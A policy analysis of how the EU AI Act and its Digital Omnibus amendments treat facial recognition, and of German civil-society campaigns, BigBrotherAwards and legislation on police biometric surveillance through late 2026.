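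The Omnibus postponed Article 26(10) of the AI Act until December 2027. Until then, the Act does not require police to seek approval for a retrospective search, and its prohibition of untargeted searches does not apply. Only national law and data protection law limit these searches.

Public authorities have longer, until 2 August 2030, to comply for systems that are already on the market when the rules start to apply and whose design does not change significantly. The 2024 Act already contained this deadline, but the Omnibus gives manufacturers and police more time to qualify for it. The Omnibus also clarifies that if one unit is sold before the cut-off, later units of the same model qualify too. A police force could buy facial recognition software in 2028 and still use the 2030 deadline if another customer had bought the same model in 2027.

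The Omnibus left the biometric bans in Article 5 unchanged. It extended the article's list of bans to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026.

### Do the exceptions legitimise surveillance?

Digitalcourage seems to have left the detailed assessment of the final text to its allies. In *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance*, a press release on the December 2023 deal, the Reclaim Your Face coalition objected that the Act would leave most biometric mass surveillance practices legal and set conditions for their use. The April 2024 analysis is more thorough, but it names contributors instead of signatories. Its closing line credits all organisations in the coalition, but this does not show that Digitalcourage approved the text.

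The contributors argued that a ban with large exceptions can have the opposite of its intended effect, because it signals that some forms of mass surveillance are acceptable. Patrick Breyer called the Act "an instruction manual" for governments that want to introduce mass surveillance. EDRi added that no EU country had ever explicitly allowed live facial recognition in public, so the exceptions were a step towards legalising it. EDRi's claim may be slightly too broad, since Saxony's 2019 police law had permitted automated face matching near the border.

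The Act restricts live identification more than the criticism suggests. EDRi concedes in its guide that EU data protection law for the police did not expressly prohibit the technology, although EDRi knew of no data protection authority that had ever approved it. The Act makes it illegal by default. A government that wants to use it must get a law through parliament, which opponents can then challenge in court. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic chapter on Article 5, notes that the final Act also contains more bans than the Commission's original proposal, which had none on emotion recognition, crime prediction, biometric categorisation or scraping.

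Still, a government that wants live identification now has a list of purposes the EU has accepted, and can present its bill as implementing European law. How far the Act legitimises surveillance therefore depends on how many parliaments use the exceptions.

The critics have a better case on recorded footage, though one of their arguments goes too far. Article 26(10) may set a lower threshold than data protection law, as they warned, but it expressly leaves that law in force, so the police must meet that law's standard too. The danger is that, in practice, officers and judges will treat the newer, more specific rule as sufficient.

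Member states may also pass stricter laws on both kinds of identification. Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi (2024) concluded in *EU Parliament votes on AI Act*, published on the day of the vote, that it would be up to member states to close the loopholes. EDRi considered Germany and Austria the most likely to adopt a full ban. Before the Act's final approval, Austria's government had called the exceptions for live identification "too far-reaching". But the option to pass stricter laws helps little where a government wants more surveillance, and it means campaigners have to fight in up to 27 countries instead of just in Brussels.

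### Budapest Pride

A Hungarian law from March 2025 allows facial recognition at Pride events and lets police ban the marches. Attending a banned march is a minor offence, punishable by a fine.

Live identification of the marchers would violate Article 5. Their offence is not on the list, and a fine falls well short of the four-year prison sentence required. EDRi had written in 2024 that using live identification to monitor a demonstration "would always be illegal" under both the Act and data protection law. Hungary could not avoid this by passing a national law, because such a law may only permit what the Act's exceptions cover.

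The law is less clear if police photograph the marchers and compare the pictures with a database the next day. The ban on live identification would not apply, and Article 26(10) is not yet in force. Even after December 2027, the police might claim the exemption for identifying a suspect for the first time, since a photograph of someone at a banned march is evidence of the offence. Marchers would have to rely mainly on data protection law and their right to assemble.

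## What has Digitalcourage done about facial recognition in Germany since the Act?

Since 2024, Digitalcourage has opposed facial recognition in Germany mainly through its BigBrotherAwards, which it gave to Saxony's police in 2024 and to the federal interior minister in 2025. Other organisations led the campaign for a national ban.

Under the AI Act, the Bundestag could keep live identification illegal by not passing a law to permit it, because police need a national law before they can use the Act's exceptions. It could instead pass a stricter ban of its own, which could also cover recorded footage and private companies.

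### The proposal for a German ban

On 13 March 2024, the day the European Parliament adopted the Act, 17 organisations asked the Bundestag to ban every form of remote biometric identification in Germany. Digitalcourage did not sign their open letter, AlgorithmWatch's *Menschenrechte schützen* (2024). The signatories included Amnesty International, the Chaos Computer Club, the Catholic charity Caritas and a federation of legal aid groups for football fans.

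The demand became a draft legal text in June, when the Bundestag's interior committee held a hearing on changes to the Federal Data Protection Act. In *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung*, Simone Ruf (2024) of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties organisation, proposed adding one sentence to make it unlawful to process personal data with remote biometric identification systems in publicly accessible spaces. She proposed inserting it in two parts of the law so that it would bind companies as well as authorities.

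Her ban covered both live and recorded footage. Ruf accepted that live identification poses a particular risk, because police can seize the person on the spot. But retrospective searches let police reconstruct someone's movements over a long period, and give authorities a reason to keep footage for longer.

EU law allowed a national ban, since both the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) permit stricter national rules on biometric data. But under the German constitution, each state makes its own laws on how its police prevent crime, so a federal ban would apply to state police only when they investigate offences. Ruf therefore added a second rule, forbidding authorities to process data that someone else had collected with such systems under another law. Otherwise a state could allow its police to scan crowds and pass the matches to investigators as leads.

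The proposal also had a weakness that Ruf considered harmless at the time. More specific federal laws override the Federal Data Protection Act, and in 2024 none of them permitted remote identification. Her ban would have stopped police from relying on vague general powers, as some forces were already doing, but a later Bundestag majority could still have passed a specific law permitting remote identification, as happened in 2026.

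The alliance Gesichtserkennung stoppen, which had included Digitalcourage in 2020, took up the idea. In *Gesichtserkennung Stoppen. Jetzt!* (2024), the digital policy association D64 invited citizens to send a ready-made email asking the responsible members of the Bundestag to add the ban. D64 and the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte both listed the ban among their aims in the Bundestag's lobbying register. AlgorithmWatch spoke for the alliance in its submission to parliament, *Stellungnahme zu den Gesetzentwürfen zur „Verbesserung der Terrorismusbekämpfung“* (2024). These three organisations led the effort most visibly. The governing coalition broke up in 2024 without adopting the ban.

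### What Digitalcourage signed

In September 2024 the governing parties proposed a first security package, which would have let police and migration authorities compare faces and voices with material from the internet. In Digitale Gesellschaft's *Haltung zeigen*, 21 organisations asked the Bundestag to reject it, but Digitalcourage was again not among them. The Bundesrat, the chamber of state governments, stopped the new police powers, but the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees gained the power to identify asylum seekers through such comparisons.

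Digitalcourage did sign the next joint text, addressed to the incoming government before the coalition agreement of May 2025. In Humanistische Union's *Eine digitale Brandmauer errichten*, 24 organisations set out twelve demands for what they called a digital firewall against fascism. They wanted the government to ban biometric mass surveillance of public spaces and "untargeted" biometric analysis of the internet, and to withdraw the migration office's new power. They also rejected all predictive policing.

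The wording on facial recognition is narrower than in the two letters of 2024, which opposed all remote biometric identification. Like the citizens' initiative, it does not rule out searches for a single suspect. Digitalcourage did not sign the other letters, but this does not show that it disagreed with them, because the lists of signatories do not include reasons for an organisation's absence.

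### Saxony's cameras and the 2024 award

At the BigBrotherAwards gala in Bielefeld on 11 October 2024, the prize for authorities went to Saxony's police, represented by the state's interior minister, Armin Schuster. The jury chose them for PerIS ("person identification system"), the technology police had used under the Saxon border law that Digitalcourage had opposed in 2018.

Frank Rosengart of the Chaos Computer Club made the allegations in the speech, but Sebastian Lisken of Digitalcourage repeated the main ones in EDRi's *German federal health minister, Shein and Deutsche Bahn ‘awarded’* (2024).

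PerIS cameras stood beside roads in border towns such as Görlitz and Zittau. *Saxony Police* (Rosengart, 2024) describes how they recorded faces through car windows. Software measured each face and compared it with photographs of people the police were looking for. The police could also store data on a car's movements and follow its journey from their desks. The cameras inevitably captured other drivers, pedestrians and cyclists.

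The legal basis for the border cameras expired at the end of 2023, and there are two explanations for why Saxony did not renew it. Rosengart credited members of the state parliament who had challenged the law in Saxony's constitutional court, since the ministry announced the end of PerIS in its existing form before the court ruled. Ruf told the Bundestag that the state let the power expire because an official evaluation had found it ineffective. Both may have played a part.

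Rosengart's more serious allegation concerned a mobile version of PerIS, which police can hide in a parked car or a bush. The border law had permitted only visible cameras, but Saxony acquired the covert equipment and lent it to police forces across almost all of Germany. Those forces usually justified its use with a general rule on video observation in the Code of Criminal Procedure. According to Rosengart, the police set the software to compare faces a few seconds late so that they could describe the search as retrospective. If they did, the search would probably still count as live identification under the AI Act.

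He also doubted official assurances that PerIS was used only in limited investigations with a judge's order. Police in Brandenburg had said the same about Kesy, a number-plate scanner that won a BigBrotherAward in 2020. It later emerged that some court order had almost always been in force, so the cameras had recorded nearly all year and collected millions of entries in a database. A regional court then found this permanent recording unlawful, according to Borchers (2024) in *Big Brother Award 2024*. Individually approved searches can therefore add up to continuous surveillance, though the Kesy case does not prove that this happened with PerIS.

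Saxony's data protection commissioner, Juliane Hundert, supported the central legal criticism in March 2025. She said in *Neuer Bericht zum Datenschutz in Sachsen* (Sächsische Datenschutz- und Transparenzbeauftragte, 2025) that live matching in public spaces had no legal basis now that the AI Act was in force. She added that retrospective matching of large numbers of people also needed a clear law with safeguards, and that the Code of Criminal Procedure did not contain one.

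If Hundert is right, a delay of a few seconds would not have helped the police, because they lacked a legal basis either way. This was a regulator's opinion, not a court judgment, and politicians could still pass the missing law.

### The security package and the 2025 award

The new interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, revived the plans for internet searches. His ministry's drafts of June 2025 combined them with software, possibly from the American company Palantir, that would analyse data from many police databases at once.

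AlgorithmWatch (2026) lists the face-matching powers in the revised bills:

- The Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police could compare biometric data with the internet to prevent threats.
- Criminal investigators could do so to clarify the facts of a case, or to identify or find a suspect or witness.
- The migration office could use the method to identify foreigners who have no valid passport.

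Dobrindt received the 2025 BigBrotherAward for authorities. He was the 14th interior minister to win one, by Borchers's count in *Data protection over the long haul*. The speaker was Elisabeth Niekrenz, a lawyer who had argued against facial recognition at stations on behalf of Digitale Gesellschaft in 2020. The jury also includes Rena Tangens of Digitalcourage.

In *Federal Minister of the Interior Alexander Dobrindt*, Niekrenz (2025) focused on face search engines such as Clearview AI and PimEyes. A user uploads a snapshot of a stranger, and the service finds other pictures of the same face online, perhaps from an old party or a demonstration. To do this, the company must first take biometric measurements from the pictures of everyone it finds, nearly all of whom are suspected of nothing. Niekrenz argued that this violates Article 9 of the GDPR, which gives biometric data special protection.

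She accused Dobrindt of planning to work with these companies and so legitimising "illegal spying machines". She found it especially paradoxical that a state under the rule of law would use them to find witnesses. The migration office had received its power first, and she expected such powers to spread from migrants to serious crime and then to minor offences such as tax evasion.

Niekrenz did not argue from the AI Act's ban on building facial recognition databases. That argument appears in the open letters that Digitalcourage did not sign, including Chaos Computer Club's *Alle werden überwacht* (2025), which 20 organisations sent to the government in August 2025. The organisations argued that authorities would need a huge database of everyone pictured on the internet to search it for a face, and that Article 5 of the Act prohibits such databases.

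### Can police search the internet without a banned database?

The government justifies online face searches by pointing to a gap in police powers. The police may compare a suspect's photograph only with their own databases, while private individuals can use a commercial face search engine. In the coalition agreement, the governing parties therefore promised to let security authorities match faces with publicly accessible internet data for certain purposes. Supporters also note that journalists use such tools. Verfassungsblog's *„Aber die Journalisten dürfen das doch auch“* (2026) answers that it is uncertain whether journalists may legally do so. It also criticises the draft for leaving open which data the police may use, how reliable the software must be and who checks the matches.

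The revised bills require authorities to delete the data they collect from the internet once they have made a comparison, which suggests that the government wants to avoid a permanent database. AlgorithmWatch commissioned a report from Lewandowski, a researcher at Hamburg University of Applied Sciences, on whether a search is technically possible without one. The Bundestag's research service then reviewed his report in *Biometrischer Abgleich mit Bildern aus dem Internet* (2026).

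Lewandowski counted any structured, searchable collection as a database, even a temporary one. He then considered how the police might manage without it:

- **Searching the web live:** Software would download pictures only after the police had made a request, measure each face, compare it with the suspect's and delete the picture. This would take months or years, and the internet would change in the meantime.
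- **Searching selected sites:** A single platform can hold billions of images, so this would still be impractical and would miss pictures elsewhere.
- **Using the platforms' own interfaces:** Few platforms offer them, and those that do restrict access.
- **Using ordinary image search engines:** These find pictures with similar text or a similar appearance, which are rarely pictures of the same person.

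He concluded that a practical search is impossible without a database. Three experts consulted by the research service agreed on all essential points. They added that the necessary information could be stored in less obvious forms, such as the internal values of a neural network, or on another company's servers, though this would only move the storage elsewhere.

The legal question is still open, because Article 5 prohibits only certain ways of building a database. According to the Left party's motion *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme* (Vogtschmidt, Bünger and colleagues, 2026), the research service also identified methods that might be lawful. The ban might not apply if investigators collect images for a targeted investigation, or if they build the database without AI. It covers faces but not voices or ways of walking, and the Act exempts national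 security.

The exception for targeted investigations may have little practical use, because a small collection made for one case is easier to defend under Article 5 but less likely to contain the suspect. Searching most of the public internet would be more useful but much harder to describe as targeted.

Police might also try to avoid the problem by having a company do the search. The bills would allow this, and except in asylum cases the company could be outside Europe, according to the *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme im Rahmen der Verbändebeteiligung* (2026), a statement by 15 organisations. The police could then argue that they had not built a database themselves. Ruf wrote in 2024 that the AI Act clearly ruled out using PimEyes or Clearview, but a court would still have to decide whether an officer who submits one photograph is "using" a system that builds a database. Niekrenz's objection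 applies either way, because she considers the company's collection of the data illegal in itself.

The 15 organisations also objected that the bills did not require a judge's approval, and that deletion would be hard to enforce once a company had the data. They wanted the government to withdraw the bills because they thought better procedures could not make the powers constitutional.

Digitalcourage was not among them either, and the 2026 awards did not cover the subject again. BigBrotherAwards (2026) lists prizes for a Protestant church's use of Microsoft services, EU plans to change data protection law, a planned merger by Deutsche Telekom and social media bans for young people.

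### Where matters stand in late 2026

On 25 September 2026, the day of that year's awards, the Bundestag approved live facial recognition for the Federal Police, which is responsible for Germany's borders and railway stations. The power is part of a reform of the Federal Police Act, which is separate from the security package.

The governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats had added the provision by an amendment in July. It allows the Federal Police to use live recognition in "special danger situations" at stations and other places in its area of responsibility, according to taz's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026). The Bundestag passed the bill that month without the required absolute majority, so it had to repeat the final vote in September. The bill then won that majority and the Bundesrat's approval, as Abendzeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026)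 reports.

Germany has therefore adopted the kind of national law that the AI Act requires for live identification. The Federal Police must still keep to the Act's three purposes and get approval for each search. The power is narrower than the interior ministry's shelved 2020 plan for stations and airports, but it reverses the previous coalition's promise.

Hesse had already introduced live facial recognition around Frankfurt's main station in summer 2025. In its motion, the Left party describes this as the first regular use in Germany. The ban Ruf proposed for the Federal Data Protection Act would not have covered state police who scan a crowd to prevent crimes, as in Frankfurt.

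The security package has not got as far. The Bundestag first debated the new digital powers on 8 July 2026, and its interior committee heard experts on the three bills on 21 September. The experts' opinions ranged from approval, in some cases with requests for changes, to complete rejection, according to the parliamentary news service's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026). The Bundestag had not yet held its final vote at that point.

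Germany also needs a law to implement the AI Act, mainly to decide which authorities will supervise it. The government's bill, Bundestag paper 21/4594, could have included a stricter ban on facial recognition. But in March 2026, Vogtschmidt and colleagues complained that the version the cabinet approved contains no restrictions on remote biometric identification.

The Left's motion asked the government to propose a ban on live and retrospective identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition in public spaces. Digitalcourage and its allies had made similar demands in Brussels. The Left is in opposition, and the governing parties voted for live recognition four months after the motion. The motion also called for an EU-wide moratorium as part of the Digital Omnibus, but the final Omnibus did not include one.

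Enforcement against PimEyes has been slow. Niekrenz said in 2025 that the data protection commissioner of Baden-Württemberg was conducting proceedings that could lead to a fine. The article she cited dates from January 2023, so the case had been open for more than two and a half years. In the meantime PimEyes had moved from Poland to the Seychelles and then to Georgia, which she saw as an attempt to escape the authorities. European regulators had fined Clearview AI several times but had not managed to collect the money.

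In a March 2026 motion, the Left party accused the supervisory authorities of serious failure because such services were still spreading. A German ban would be just as hard to enforce against companies abroad, but it could stop German authorities from becoming their customers.
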